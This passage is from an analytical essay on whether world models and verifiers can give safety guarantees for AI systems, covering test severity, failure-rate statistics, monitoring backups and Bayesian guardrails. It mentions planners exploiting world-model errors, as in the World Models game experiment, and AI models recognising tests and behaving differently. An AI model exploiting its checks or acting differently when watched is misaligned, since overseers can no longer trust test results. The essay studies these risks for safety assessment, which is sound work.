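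As a comparison, the researchers gave another model the true masses, speeds and positions, and the search then recovered Newton's law. This shows that the search could find the right formula, but not that a transformer with a good grasp of gravity would have passed, because the transformer had to work out the masses from the orbits. It may also have contained knowledge that the extra training failed to bring out. However, tests on simpler problems support the same conclusion. On a line with five positions, all of the transformer's moves were legal. But when the researchers taught it new tasks, it scored only 0.48 for treating different routes to the same position alike, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative.

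These results count against some of the claims a safety proof might rely on, but not others. The orbit model passed a good test of the claim that it predicts positions in solar systems like those in its training data, so a verifier that needs only those predictions can use it. That test doesn't support the claim that the model would still be right after a change it had never seen, such as a rocket firing its engine.

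### Newer tests of learned simulators

Many learned world models now generate video of what will happen next, and researchers have begun to test how well these models capture physics. The survey *Do World Models Make Better Robots?* (2026) covers 34 world-model benchmarks, all of which score predictions without letting anything act on them. It finds that questions about what would have happened otherwise are the least developed area.

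The *Qwen-RobotWorld Technical Report* (2026) lists five general video models that score at least 0.99 out of 1 for obeying Newton's laws on WorldModelBench, and 1.00 for gravity. These scores are good evidence only if a model with faulty physics would have scored lower. If a model made gravity 20% too weak, a ball dropped from one metre would land after 0.50 seconds instead of 0.45. That difference is about one frame of film, and a judge who only watches the video could easily miss it.

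*World Models' Last Exam in Physics* (2026) takes measurements from generated videos in 40 controlled tasks on subjects such as mechanics, optics and fluids. *From Generation to Simulation* (2026) describes What-If World, a benchmark of 319 pairs of cases that differ in one condition, which checks whether the consequences change in the right direction. That is closer to what a safety case needs, but a verifier also needs the size of the change. It can't use the fact that robots take longer to stop on wet floors without a figure for how much longer. *MultiEcho* (2026) experiments on trained models with fixed settings to find the rule by which each one responds to an intervention. Testers could then compare that rule with the real response.

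A failed test is also harder to use when the model is learned. *Physical AI* (2026) points out that engineers can usually trace an error in a conventional simulator to a particular parameter or missing mechanism, whereas an error in a learned model is spread across its weights. The hierarchy of checks that helped astronomers tell a bad telescope from a bad theory is therefore much less useful here. Testers can still check separate claims about a learned model, such as its error on wet floors, but retraining the model to fix one failure can change its other results, so they would have to repeat all the tests.

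### When the tested parts work together

Lützow and colleagues prove that conformance can carry over from parts to a whole. If each part's model encloses everything the part can do, the combined model encloses everything the system can do, whether the parts work in sequence, side by side or in a feedback loop with a delay. They combined separate models of the brake's hydraulic unit and its friction in this way. The resulting set of possible behaviors was wider than the one from a single model of the whole brake.

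The statistical guarantee also carries over, but it depends on the total number of limits, which is 21: 18 in the hydraulic model and three in the friction model. With eight stops, the formula gives 1 − 21/9, which is negative and so guarantees nothing.

The theorem also requires each part's model to hold for the inputs that the part will get from the others. Suppose the warehouse robot's engineers test the brakes in an empty hall, where braking starts 0.2 seconds after a detection, and test the scanner with one person at a time. Both parts pass. In a crowded aisle, the scanner must track 20 people, the processor falls behind, and the delay grows to 0.5 seconds. At 2 metres per second, this adds 0.6 metres to the stopping distance. A wet, loaded stop now takes 1.96 metres on average, and the robot hits a person it detected 1.75 metres away. Both test results were correct for the conditions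 covered, but only a test of the whole robot in a crowd, or of the software under that load, would have exposed the fault.

Parts can also fail together because of a shared cause. Say the robot has a scanner and a camera, and each misses one person in 1,000. If the misses are independent, both miss the same person one time in a million. But suppose they miss people only when water on the floor causes glare, which happens 1% of the time. During glare, each independently misses one person in ten. Each still misses one person in 1,000 overall, but both miss the same person one time in 10,000, a hundred times as often. Separate tests of the scanner and the camera cannot reveal the difference.

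Nobody can test every combination. Five conditions with four settings each, such as four kinds of floor and four levels of crowding, give 1,024 combinations. A well-chosen set of 16 tests can include every *pair* of settings. Those tests would produce the delay in the crowded aisle if it required only crowding and load on the processor. But they would include only a quarter of the possible combinations of settings for any three conditions, so they could easily miss a fault that requires a crowd, a wet floor and a full load together.

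People and AI systems also respond to what is being tested. Dalrymple and colleagues mention that drivers may become more aggressive around self-driving cars once they are used to them. A claim about how close workers come to the robot could pass a test in the first month and be false by the sixth.

An AI system that plans its actions with the world model can cause a similar problem much faster. *Physical AI* warns that a system trained inside a world model may learn to exploit the model's errors. This can happen without any intent to deceive. Suppose a planner compares 1,000 routes that all leave the same actual gap between the robot and the nearest person. The model's estimates of the gap have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 5 centimetres. If the planner picks the route with the largest estimated gap, that estimate will be about 16 centimetres too large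 on average. Dr Hack selected the best of 20 groups of patients in much the same way. Tests on randomly chosen routes would correctly find a typical error of 5 centimetres but miss the larger error on the routes the robot takes. Testers therefore have to measure the gap on routes the planner has chosen, and again whenever the planner changes.

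## How much testing a safety guarantee would need

Without the assumption of a normal distribution, the robot's 25 clean stops gave a severity of only 0.22 to the claim that at least 99% of stops end within the limit. Safety standards usually concern failures much rarer than one in 100. The same calculation gives the number of trials those standards require.

Suppose a component has the same chance of failing on every trial, the trials are independent, and n of them produce no failures. This result agrees with the claim that the failure rate is below p, so condition S1 holds. If the claim is false, the rate is p or higher, and p itself is the hardest of these values to detect. A component with failure rate p gets through n trials without failing with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Any failure would have agreed less well with the claim, so

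SEV(failure rate below p) = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If a system runs 3,000 trials without a failure, the claim that its failure rate is below 0.001 has a severity of 0.95. For any small failure rate p, reaching the same severity takes about 3/p trials without a failure. If one failure occurs during the test, the number of trials needed for the 0.001 claim rises from 3,000 to about 4,700.

To be likely to pass, a component must be much more reliable than the claim requires. One that fails once in 2,000 trials, half the permitted rate, has only a 22% chance of completing 3,000 trials without a failure. For a 95% chance of passing, it can fail only about once in 58,000 trials.

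### From one step to a million

Dalrymple and colleagues explain in a footnote how a world model's errors affect a guarantee. Suppose the verifier proves that an AI system meets its specification for n steps, and the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step. The system will then meet the specification in the real world with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. The table combines this bound with the formula for severity.

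| Model error per step, at most | Guarantee over a million steps | Clean steps needed for a severity of 0.95 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in a million | 37% | 3 million |
| 1 in 10 million | 90% | 30 million |
| 1 in 100 million | 99% | 300 million |
| 1 in a billion | 99.9% | 3 billion |

At ten steps a second, the warehouse robot takes about 28 hours to complete a million steps and nine and a half years to complete three billion. A company could afford to run a hundred robots, which would finish the three billion in five weeks. But that test would support a guarantee for only 28 hours of work. A 99.9% guarantee for a year of work would take the hundred robots 30 years, because their combined running time has to be about 3,000 times as long as the period the guarantee covers.

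The tested steps also have to resemble those the system will take in use. A robot that spends hours in one quiet aisle repeats nearly the same step, just as readings taken in quick succession at the water plant gave nearly the same information.

If 3,000 robots each worked for a year without an accident, that would support the 99.9% claim directly, without a world model or verifier. The advantage of a world model is that developers may be able to use the same tests again. Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025) expects developers to spread the cost of a model by reusing it with many AI systems. That works if a new system gets into the same situations as the old one, which is doubtful if the new system plans better.

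### What reliability engineers found

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli considered an aircraft computer with a one-in-a-billion probability of failing during a ten-hour flight. Such a computer would run for an average of ten billion hours, or over 1.1 million years, before failing. Testing 10,000 computers at once would shorten the average wait for the first failure to 114 years.

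Fixing bugs and extrapolating the improvement doesn't shorten the testing time enough. For one program, Butler and Finelli fitted a curve to the failure rates after each of six repairs. According to the curve, the programmers would have to remove 23 bugs, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years.

Systems that seldom act need much less testing. If each test takes a tenth of a second, a system that handles ten inputs a second needs over a million years of testing to reach the same standard. One that handles a single input a day needs 1.3 years, and one that handles a single input a month needs 16 days. Butler and Finelli thought these figures optimistic, because systems that act less often usually take longer to process each input and someone has to decide whether each answer was right.

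Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion by Bayesian means. For an observer who starts with no opinion, a program that has run for t hours without failing has an even chance of running for another t hours without failing. Likewise, after t hours without failure, the claim that the median time to failure exceeds t hours has a severity of 0.5. Littlewood and Strigini also cite data on large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in some 5,000 years of running.

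In a newsletter retrospective, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) noted that cheap computers had made very long simulated tests feasible. The main doubts had shifted to whether the test equipment was sound and whether the program that checked the results was correct. They denied ever having set a fixed limit on what testing can show, since the limit depends on the system and the budget. They also complained that nobody was recording how often a "proved" property turns out to be false. Such a record would help anyone judging a safety proof.

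Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety* (2016), applied the zero-failure formula to self-driving cars. Crashes on American roads killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that self-driving cars do no worse, a company would have to drive them 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years. Estimating such a death rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same hundred cars. Kalra and Paddock concluded that companies could not drive this far before putting the cars on sale.

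Waymo's driverless taxis have since covered most of that distance while carrying passengers. Quartz (2026) reports that they had driven over 220 million miles by March 2026, with 94% fewer crashes causing serious or fatal injury than human drivers on the same routes. Waymo says the fleet drives over 4 million miles a week, and at that rate it would have passed 275 million in about July.

That distance supports the claim about deaths only if no one died. One death would raise the required distance to about 435 million miles. The taxis also drive only on mapped city roads, whereas the figure of 1.09 covers every kind of road and vehicle. Strictly, a major software change also restarts the count.

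More common harms are much easier to test. In Atlanta, Waymo (2026) found that its taxis had 86% fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers would have had over 5.4 million miles, a statistically significant difference. Human drivers would have had about 1.2 crashes with serious or fatal injuries over that distance. Even if the taxis had none, the claim that they have fewer such crashes than human drivers would have a severity of only 0.70.

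### Ways to make testing cheaper

Testers can concentrate on dangerous conditions. Suppose strong glare affects one step in 10,000, and the claim is that the robot's model errs on fewer than one step in ten million. If the model errs only in glare, the claim means that it errs on fewer than one in 1,000 steps in glare. Testers can create glare with a lamp, and 3,000 error-free trials under the lamp then replace 30 million ordinary ones. This is an example of *importance sampling*, in which statisticians sample the dangerous cases more often than they occur and weight each result by how common the case really is.

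The saving depends on the model erring only in glare, and testing that assumption to the same standard would still take the 30 million steps. A similar assumption can be reasonable for a bridge, because a heavier load is harder to carry. Littlewood and Strigini point out that software has no comparable measure of stress. It tends to fail on particular combinations of events that nobody would have identified as difficult.

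Simulation makes it easy to run many trials, and it is a good way to test the robot's software. But the simulator is itself a world model, and running it a billion times can't show that it represents friction or pedestrians realistically.

Redundancy could bring the largest reduction in testing. If parts such as the robot's scanner and camera failed independently, as Dalrymple and colleagues suppose in a similar example, testers could support a rate of one in a million for both failing together by testing each part only enough to support a failure rate of one in 1,000.

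Butler and Finelli consider three programs that vote on each answer. Each program is wrong once in a million runs, and the system fails when at least two are wrong on the same run. At one run a second, the system would fail about once in 100 million hours if the errors were independent. If independence isn't assumed, the chance of failure in any hour could be anywhere between zero and about 1%.

Experimenters can test whether separately written programs fail independently, at least when the programs are fairly unreliable. In 1986 John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested 27 versions of one program on a million inputs. The versions failed on 0.07% of inputs on average. If they had failed independently, two or more would have failed together on at most about 170 of the million inputs. The real number was much higher, and Knight and Leveson rejected independence at the 99% confidence level. Other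 experiments confirmed the result, though some researchers disputed how much can be concluded from such experiments. Littlewood and Strigini explain that some inputs are hard for every programmer, so when one version fails on an input, the others are more likely to fail on it too. Using several versions still improves reliability, but by much less than you would expect from multiplying their failure rates.

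Nobody can check by testing whether very reliable parts fail independently. Suppose each version fails once in 10,000 hours, and two fail together once in 100,000 hours. A year of testing would show no joint failure 92% of the time. A tester who took this as proof of independence would estimate the system's failure rate at three in 100 million per hour, which is over 300 times too low.

Developers can also narrow the system's task, for example by having a robot work in a warehouse instead of a city. Testers can list the conditions in a warehouse and sample them properly, which they can't do for a city. They still have to assume that the robot stays within those conditions and that they listed the ones that matter. Narrowing the task doesn't reduce the number of failure-free trials needed to show a given failure rate, because the formula doesn't include the size of the domain.

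Verifying only a short period at a time, as Ammann suggests, reduces the testing needed by less than it seems to. If the model's error rate is one in a million per step, the guarantee over 1,000 steps is 99.9%, and supporting it takes only 3 million error-free test steps. But over a thousand such periods in a row, or a million steps, the guarantee is back to 37%. Short periods help if something between them detects an error and stops the system.

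Monitoring can reduce the testing needed. Ammann describes a design in which a simple, cautious controller takes over when observations depart from the model's predictions. The verifier then has to prove only that the system always remains in a state from which this backup can recover. If the monitor catches at least 999 of every 1,000 model errors in time, the model can err once in a million steps, instead of once in a billion, and still meet the same guarantee. Testers then need 3 million error-free steps from the model and 3,000 staged errors, all caught by the monitor, instead of 3 billion error-free steps. This leaves two assumptions untested: that real errors resemble the staged ones, and that the backup can still recover when it takes over. The second may hold for a robot that can brake, but it fails once an AI system has sent a secret to a stranger.

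All these methods do reduce the testing needed, but they make the final figure depend on an argument as well as on trials. Such arguments have a poor record. Strigini (2025), in *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight*, says that when expensive analyses conclude that accidents are as improbable as regulators require, they are often wrong. If even one such analysis in 100 contains a serious mistake, a calculated risk of one in a billion is weak evidence about the actual risk.

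### Errors that a planner finds

The zero-failure formula assumes that the system will meet the model's errors as rarely as the testers did. That is false for an AI system that uses the model to choose its plans. Suppose a model wrongly approves one random plan in ten million, and the mistake makes the plan look better than any sound one. Three million random trials would probably all be clean. But a planner that compares k plans has a probability of

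1 − (1 − ε)ᵏ

of having at least one such plan on its list, and it will choose that plan. With a million plans on the list, this is 9.5%. The planner goes wrong in about one decision in ten, although the model errs on only one random plan in ten million. To bring the risk down to one in a billion per decision, the testers would need about 3 × 10¹⁵ clean random trials. A planner that improves its plans by trial and error inside the model, instead of drawing them at random, can find even rarer mistakes.

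David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber saw this happen in an experiment for their 2018 paper *World Models*. They trained a neural network to imitate a video game in which the player dodges fireballs and scores a point for each time step survived. They then trained a player entirely inside the imitation. In early runs, the player learned to move in ways that stopped the imitation's monsters from shooting and made half-formed fireballs vanish, but these tricks didn't work in the real game.

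Ha and Schmidhuber made the imitation harder to exploit by adding randomness. With very little randomness, the player survived for an average of 2,086 steps in the imitation but 193 in the real game, where a player moving at random survived for 210. With much more randomness, it survived for 918 steps in the imitation and 1,092 in the real game. The first pair of scores overstates the planner's role, because at that setting the monsters in the imitation hardly ever fired, whatever the player did, so random testing would have exposed the fault. The vanishing fireballs are better evidence of the planner's role, because a tester would have seen them only by making the right moves.

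If a model allowed for everything that could really happen, a planner using it would have no dangerous mistakes to exploit. But random trials can show only that exceptions are rare, and the planner may find them. The formula applies again if testers try out the planner's own choices, as with the robot's routes, somewhere a failure does no harm, and count each decision as one trial. Recent AI models also often suspect that they are being tested, which makes a pass weaker evidence, because a system that can recognise a test may behave differently outside it.

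### Whether the proposal can work

Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, argues that proofs apply to symbols and not to the physical world. Before the Perseverance rover landed on Mars in 2021, engineers verified that the lander's software was free of certain internal faults, but they proved nothing about the landing itself. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and by one analysis software accounts for roughly 20% of the risk, so perfect software would still leave about 80% of it.

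Dickson is right about this, and Ammann agrees that the guarantees concern a model. But Dickson also says the proposal's supporters promise a failure rate of zero, whereas Dalrymple and colleagues accept an upper limit on the probability of harm, which is a more modest aim but still needs evidence.

Dickson also objects that the worst threats are too complicated to model. In 2022 researchers simulated one very simple cell for 20 minutes, but predicting what a new virus does to a person would mean simulating trillions of cells for years. Ammann replies that a safety check doesn't need such precision. To rule out infection, one could check each protein of the virus against each protein on the surface of human cells, and reject the virus if any pair might let it in. This check would also reject some useful gene therapies.

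The reply successfully answers the demand for a full simulation. It replaces an impossible prediction with the narrower claim that the check misses no pair that allows infection. Laboratories could test this claim on known viruses, but they would still have to assume that an engineered virus enters cells by the same routes as natural ones. The check also wouldn't cover other ways of using DNA to cause harm, such as inserting a sequence directly into a cell, which Dickson mentions.

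Dickson accepted that AI was likely to help write proofs, but thought many of the greatest difficulties lay in modelling the world and measuring its present state. Dickson expected major help with those to come only from superintelligent AI, which would be too late. That may be too pessimistic about modelling, since ARIA expects general-purpose AI to do much of the work of writing models soon, although someone still has to run the physical trials.

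One of three replies that Dalrymple and colleagues give to the charge that the world is too complex to model is that a model can include its own uncertainty, so that a less reliable model yields a weaker guarantee. That is correct, but tests have to establish how much uncertainty to include. If they show only that the error rate is at most one in a million per step, the guaranteed chance of completing a million steps without an error is 37%, and few people would act on that guarantee.

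They also argue that an AI system can be a serious danger only if it can carry out complicated plans reliably, and that sufficiently accurate models must then be possible. This is their weakest reply. An AI system needs good predictions only for the plan it chooses, which it can adjust as it goes, whereas the verifier needs a model that holds in every permitted situation. An accurate model might also exist only inside the AI system, in a form that people can't inspect. Finally, an AI system can be dangerous without being reliable, because a plan that works one time in ten can still do enormous damage.

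Their remaining reply is that every safety strategy depends on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit. This is the best argument for building one, since an assumption has to be stated before anyone can test it. But they also say that if no model is accurate enough to ensure safety, then presumably nothing can ensure it. That doesn't follow, because a fence around the robot protects people and relies on much weaker assumptions than a model of its brakes, its scanner and the workers' habits.

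In an online discussion of the paper by Dalrymple and colleagues, a critic objected that the world model would have to be nearly as intelligent as the AI system it checks. To approve a piece of code, for example, it would have to detect security holes that no human has found. A model that was only cautious would reject all code. A defender answered that the model has to predict only what the specification mentions, just as engineers can prove that a bridge will survive an earthquake of a given size without modelling the Earth's climate.

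Both are right about their own examples. The bridge is an easy case because a few measurable forces determine whether it stands. Whether an AI system ever manipulates anyone doesn't depend on such a short list of causes, so the critic's objection applies in full to a specification that it must never do so.

In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds (2024) likes formal verification but thinks many papers claim too much for it. Replying to Ammann, Hatfield-Dodds complained that advocates cite well-understood, closed domains to argue that the method is feasible, but cite the dangers of advanced AI in general to argue that it is important. This is a fair criticism. Ammann recommends the approach for power grids, supply chains and software, but not for chatbots or problems that depend on what individual people do. Secure infrastructure would limit the damage a hostile AI system could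 cause, but that is a smaller benefit than a guarantee about the AI system itself.

Monitoring would be useful even with a real guarantee, because the guarantee holds only if the model is accurate, and the monitor checks whether it still is. Hatfield-Dodds also called monitoring an excellent idea, but concluded too quickly that a real guarantee would make it pointless.

### What testers can do now

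The table applies the zero-failure formula to four claims about the warehouse robot. Each would need a severity of 0.95.

| Claim | Clean trials | Time needed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The emergency stop fails on fewer than 1 in 1,000 demands | 3,000 | 50 hours, at one a minute |
| The software misses its time limit in fewer than 1 in a million cycles | 3 million | 83 hours, at ten a second |
| The scanner misses fewer than 1 in 100,000 people | 300,000 | 35 days, at one every 10 seconds |
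| The robot injures someone less than once in 10 million hours | 30 million hours | 3.4 years, with 1,000 robots |

Testers can carry out the first three tests before the robot is used around the public. They know what counts as a failure, can repeat the trial cheaply, and can choose the conditions. The same is true of brakes, valves, shutdown systems that rarely activate, and software whose inputs they can generate automatically. For the stopping distance, assuming a normal distribution reduced the trials needed from hundreds to 25, but testers can check that assumption near the middle of the range and hardly at all in the tails.

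The claim about injuries has to be tested in use. A company can do this gradually, starting with slow robots and few people, as long as it keeps counting injuries and is willing to stop. Claims about how people will behave after years with a system are harder to test, because no short test reproduces those years. Waymo could gather its evidence on public roads because after a crash, however bad, the company can learn from it and the rest of the fleet can keep running. Nobody can gather evidence this way about a failure that allows no recovery.

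## Whether a probability distribution over world models can replace severe tests

When a failure would be irreversible, we cannot wait for it to show which world model was wrong. Bayesians propose keeping many models instead of one, and allowing an action only if every still-plausible model predicts little harm. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) works out when this rule gives a guarantee.

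They imagine a committee whose members hold different theories, one of which is correct, though nobody knows which. A vote could be dangerous, because the others may outvote the member who is right. But if the committee acts only when its most worried member thinks the risk is small, the true risk can be no larger than that member's estimate. To stop far-fetched worries from blocking everything, the committee ignores theories that the data have made very improbable.

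### The most pessimistic plausible theory

Suppose a plan calls for sending the warehouse robot towards a crowded aisle at full speed, which will heat its brakes. The engineers have three theories about the brakes but have tested these theories only with the brakes cold.

| Theory | Prior | Posterior after the cold tests | Share of the total for this theory and all more probable ones | Probability that the run injures someone |
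| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The brakes are sound | 45% | 90% | 100% | 1 in a million |
| The brakes are worn | 54% | 8% | 8.2% | 1 in 1,000 |
| The brakes work when cold but fail on half of all hot stops | 1% | 2% | 2% | 1 in 2 |

The average risk over the theories is about 1%. The guardrail instead uses the highest risk among the theories whose share in the fourth column is at least some threshold α. If α is 0.0004, all three theories qualify, the highest risk is 50%, and the guardrail blocks the run.

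The theorem gives the α that a guarantee requires. If

α < δ × (prior probability of the true theory)

then with probability at least 1 − δ, at every moment and for every action,

P(harm; true theory) ≤ the highest P(harm; τ) among the plausible theories τ

The proof uses the same kind of inequality as the bound on misleading Bayes factors. Bad luck can lower the posterior probability of the true theory, but the chance that it ever falls below δ times its prior is at most δ. The lowest prior in the table is 1%, so whichever theory is true, its posterior has at most a 5% chance of ever falling below 0.05%. An α of 0.0004 (0.04%) is below that threshold, so the true theory stays in the plausible set with a probability of at least 95%.

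Unlike tests on random plans, this guarantee covers every action at once, so a planner can't defeat it by searching a million plans for one that the model wrongly approves. It also allows observations to depend on one another. For independent observations from an unchanging source, Bengio and colleagues prove a simpler version that uses only the theory with the highest product of posterior probability and predicted harm. But that version holds only after some number of observations that the theorem doesn't specify.

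Both versions assume that the true theory is on the list with a prior above zero, and that someone can calculate the posteriors exactly. Choosing α also requires guessing how low the true theory's prior might be. With a million equally probable theories, a 95% guarantee needs an α below 1 in 20 million, so the guardrail has to account for some very improbable theories.

Bengio and colleagues tried the method on a simulated slot machine with ten arms. The average payout of each arm depended on a hidden list of ten zeros and ones, which the player had to infer from earlier payouts. A payout above a certain limit made the machine explode and ended the game, so seeking high payouts conflicted with safety. Each of the 1,024 possible lists counted as a theory, and all were equally probable at the start. A 95% guarantee therefore requires an α below about 0.00005.

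The experiment consisted of 10,000 games of up to 25 rounds. With α close to 0, the guardrail rejected almost every action, so there were few explosions but the player won little. With α close to 1, it rarely intervened and the machine often exploded. At intermediate values, it performed about as well as a guardrail that averaged the theories' predictions. The experiment shows how much caution the guarantee can require, even in a game where the true theory is always on the list.

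### When the true theory is missing

Suppose a coin is fair, but the only two theories considered are that it lands heads 60% of the time and that it does so 40% of the time. Each head multiplies the odds in favour of the first theory by 1.5, and each tail divides them by 1.5. After 10,000 tosses, the numbers of heads and tails typically differ by about 100, which makes the odds about 4 × 10¹⁷ to 1 in favour of one of the two false theories. Bengio and colleagues prove that in cases like this the posterior never settles. If heads stands for harm and the 40% theory is ahead, the guardrail will estimate the risk at 40% when it is 50%.

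A simple significance test would expose the mistake. A coin that lands heads 40% of the time gives about 4,000 heads in 10,000 tosses, with a standard deviation of 49, so 4,950 heads would be 19 standard deviations too many. As with any Bayesian model, someone has to run this check separately.

The check works because the missing theory affects data that the tester already has. It would not work if the brakes failed only when hot and every test so far had used cold brakes. A severe tester could then report only that the claim about hot brakes was untested. A Bayesian who had given that failure some prior probability could still block the run. The Bayesian method therefore has the advantage of letting people act on a worry before anyone has tested it.

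It can even help when ordinary data cannot distinguish between two theories. One theory may predict when harm *occurs*, and the other when a sensor *records* harm. The two make the same predictions while the sensor works, but if α is small enough, the guardrail keeps both. Bengio and colleagues suggest that an AI system could then avoid ever tampering with the sensor, provided the first theory counts tampering as harm.

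### Scientist AI

Nobody can calculate exact posteriors over theories of the whole world. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) proposes a "Scientist AI", a system that would learn to explain and predict the world without pursuing goals in it. The Scientist AI could serve as a guardrail by estimating the probability that another AI system's action would cause harm, and blocking the action if that probability was too high.

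But the neural network that approximates the posterior might itself be dangerous. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, try to limit that risk. They would train the network on data that separate "someone claimed X" from "X is true", and would never reward it for the effects of its answers. Their theorem is

P(training produces a dangerous predictor) ≤ C × R

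To define R, they group all possible predictors by their distance from the ideal posterior. R is the highest proportion of dangerous predictors in any group before training. C is the largest factor by which training could increase that proportion.

Bengio and colleagues argue that R is tiny because serious harm takes many coordinated errors. In their example, a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot has to wrongly approve 100 messages to each of 100 users. If 1% of predictors make any given error, and the errors are independent, only one predictor in 10²⁰⁰⁰⁰ makes all 10,000. They offer this only as an illustration, and their theorem doesn't assume independence. Without independence, R could be far higher. If one predictor in 1,000 underrates the harm of gradual influence in general, that flaw could produce all 10,000 errors, much as glare could blind both the robot's scanner and its camera.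 R would then be at least one in 1,000.

They accept that nobody can compute C or R directly in practice, and that a search for dangerous predictors could refute the claim that R is small but could not establish it. Testing the conclusion itself would be very expensive. By the zero-failure formula, it would take 3,000 separate training runs without a dangerous predictor to show with a severity of 0.95 that fewer than one run in 1,000 produces one. The testers would also need a way to recognise a dangerous predictor.

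The guarantee also measures danger by the ideal posterior rather than the truth, so a predictor that lets a hazard through can still count as safe if the training data contain no sign of that hazard. Small risks can also add up. If each answer raises the log-odds of harm by 0.01 and the effects add, 1,000 answers multiply the odds by about 22,000. Bengio and colleagues therefore add a separate assumption that the total risk stays acceptable. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), a statement from the non-profit organisation where Bengio is scientific director, describes the work as a formal case that rests on assumptions, not an absolute guarantee.

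*AI and World Models* (2026) suggests letting neural networks propose Bayesian inferences and having ordinary software check them. These checks could catch calculation errors, but they couldn't show whether the list of theories included the true one.

### The same 3,000 trials with different priors

Priors matter even for a single component. Suppose a component completes 3,000 trials without a failure, and the claim is that its failure rate is below 0.001. The claim passes with a severity of 0.95. A Bayesian who started with a uniform prior over rates from 0 to 1 would also give the claim a probability of 0.95. But a Bayesian who put half the prior on a failure rate of exactly 0 and spread the other half evenly from 0 to 1 would give it a probability of 0.99998 after the same trials.

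Most of that increase comes from how the Bayesian spread the second half. An even spread implies that a component that can fail will usually fail very often, so 3,000 trials would almost certainly have produced a failure. The Bayesian may have had no evidence for this and chosen the even spread only for convenience.

*Conservative Bayesian inference* avoids such accidental assumptions. Assessors state only the beliefs they can defend, and then use the prior that fits those beliefs but supports the claim least. Bishop and colleagues published an early version in 2011, and Strigini, Zhao and others have extended it. Suppose the assessor commits only to a probability θ that the component never fails. The worst prior puts the rest on a failure rate of exactly 0.001, the hardest case to detect. After a run of trials without failures,

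P(failure rate below 0.001) = θ / (θ + (1 − θ)(1 − SEV))

where SEV is the severity of the claim. The trials affect the answer only through the severity, and θ has to come from other evidence.

| Prior probability that it never fails | Probability of the claim after 3,000 clean trials | Clean trials needed for a probability of 0.95 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 90% | 0.995 | 747 |
| 50% | 0.953 | 2,943 |
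| 10% | 0.69 | 5,140 |
| 0% | 0 | no number is enough |

With half the prior on "it never fails", the probability is now 0.953 instead of 0.99998.

In *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) applied a similar method to self-driving cars. Kalra and Paddock had calculated that the cars would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that they are at least as safe as human drivers. An assessor who is 90% confident beforehand that the cars are 100 times safer needs only 69 million miles, while one who is 10% confident needs 476 million. No distance would convince either assessor that the cars are *more* than 100 times safer, because neither has committed to any belief about that.

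The method can also carry evidence over to new software, but this requires strong grounds for believing that the new version is at least as safe as the old one. Suppose the old version has driven 69 million miles without a death. An assessor who is 99% sure that the new version is at least as safe needs about 19 million more miles from it. One who is 80% sure needs about 170 million, because the old version's record also fits the possibility that only the old version was safe.

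Zhao and colleagues want the initial confidence to come from verification, simulation and the record of similar systems. Littlewood and Strigini complained that nobody was keeping such a record for "proved" properties. Without one, assessors may be tempted to use a prior that only looks neutral. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, show how strong the assumptions in such a prior can be. With a uniform prior, 4,602 successes in a row give a 99% probability that a program will handle its next 46 tasks. If the assessor keeps only the probabilities that the uniform prior gives to three ranges of failure rates, the same conclusion requires between 39,000 and 47,000 successes.

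Zhao and colleagues also warn that the worst-case prior for one question can be too optimistic for another. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, similarly find that assessors can reach dangerously optimistic conclusions from records that don't separate false alarms from missed hazards, even when they try to use those records cautiously.

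### Weighing the evidence in a safety case

A *safety case* is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough to use. Bloomfield and Rushby's *Assurance 2.0* (2020) sets out a method for building one that weighs evidence with confirmation measures, a family that includes the Bayes factor. To see why this helps, suppose an assessor is already 99% sure that a brake is sound, and then tests it on equipment that can't register a failure. The brake passes and the assessor is still 99% sure, which may look impressive in a report, but the Bayes factor is 1 because a faulty brake would also have passed. The result is therefore no evidence that the brake is sound, which also follows from Mayo's weak principle.

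Bloomfield and Rushby also ask assessors to search for *defeaters*, reasons the argument might be wrong, and to record what they find. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) applies the method to an argument that an advanced AI model is safe from misuse for cyberattacks. According to the paper, the method should help compare confidence in different cases, even if it can't give an absolute probability that a system is safe.

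### Letting tests decide which theories count

The Bayesian bound can fail if the true theory has no prior weight, and severe testing gives no protection against a flaw that no test probes. For a guardrail, it would be a mistake to combine the two by admitting a theory to the prior only after it has passed severe tests. Every stop so far used cold brakes, so the theory that the brakes fail when hot is untested and would be excluded, yet including it is what protects people in the aisle. Excluding it would lower the highest risk on the list from 50% to 0.1%, even though the engineers had learned nothing about hot brakes.

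A better rule treats theories that predict harm differently from other theories. Engineers can admit such a theory on fairly weak grounds and drop it only after it fails a test it would probably have passed if it were true. Here they could heat the brakes and make 20 stops. If the brakes failed on half of all hot stops, they would work on all 20 only about once in a million attempts. Twenty successes would therefore take that theory far below α, and the guardrail would stop considering it. Cold stops would not change how probable it is relative to the theory that the brakes are sound. The engineers can use severity to choose which test to run, then Bayes' theorem to work out how the result should change the guardrail's decisions.

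Engineers can test the list of theories as well. Someone outside the team can plant hazards in a simulation or an empty warehouse and count how many the guardrail misses. A missed hazard may show that the list lacks a theory. If the guardrail catches them all, that is evidence about hazards of those kinds.

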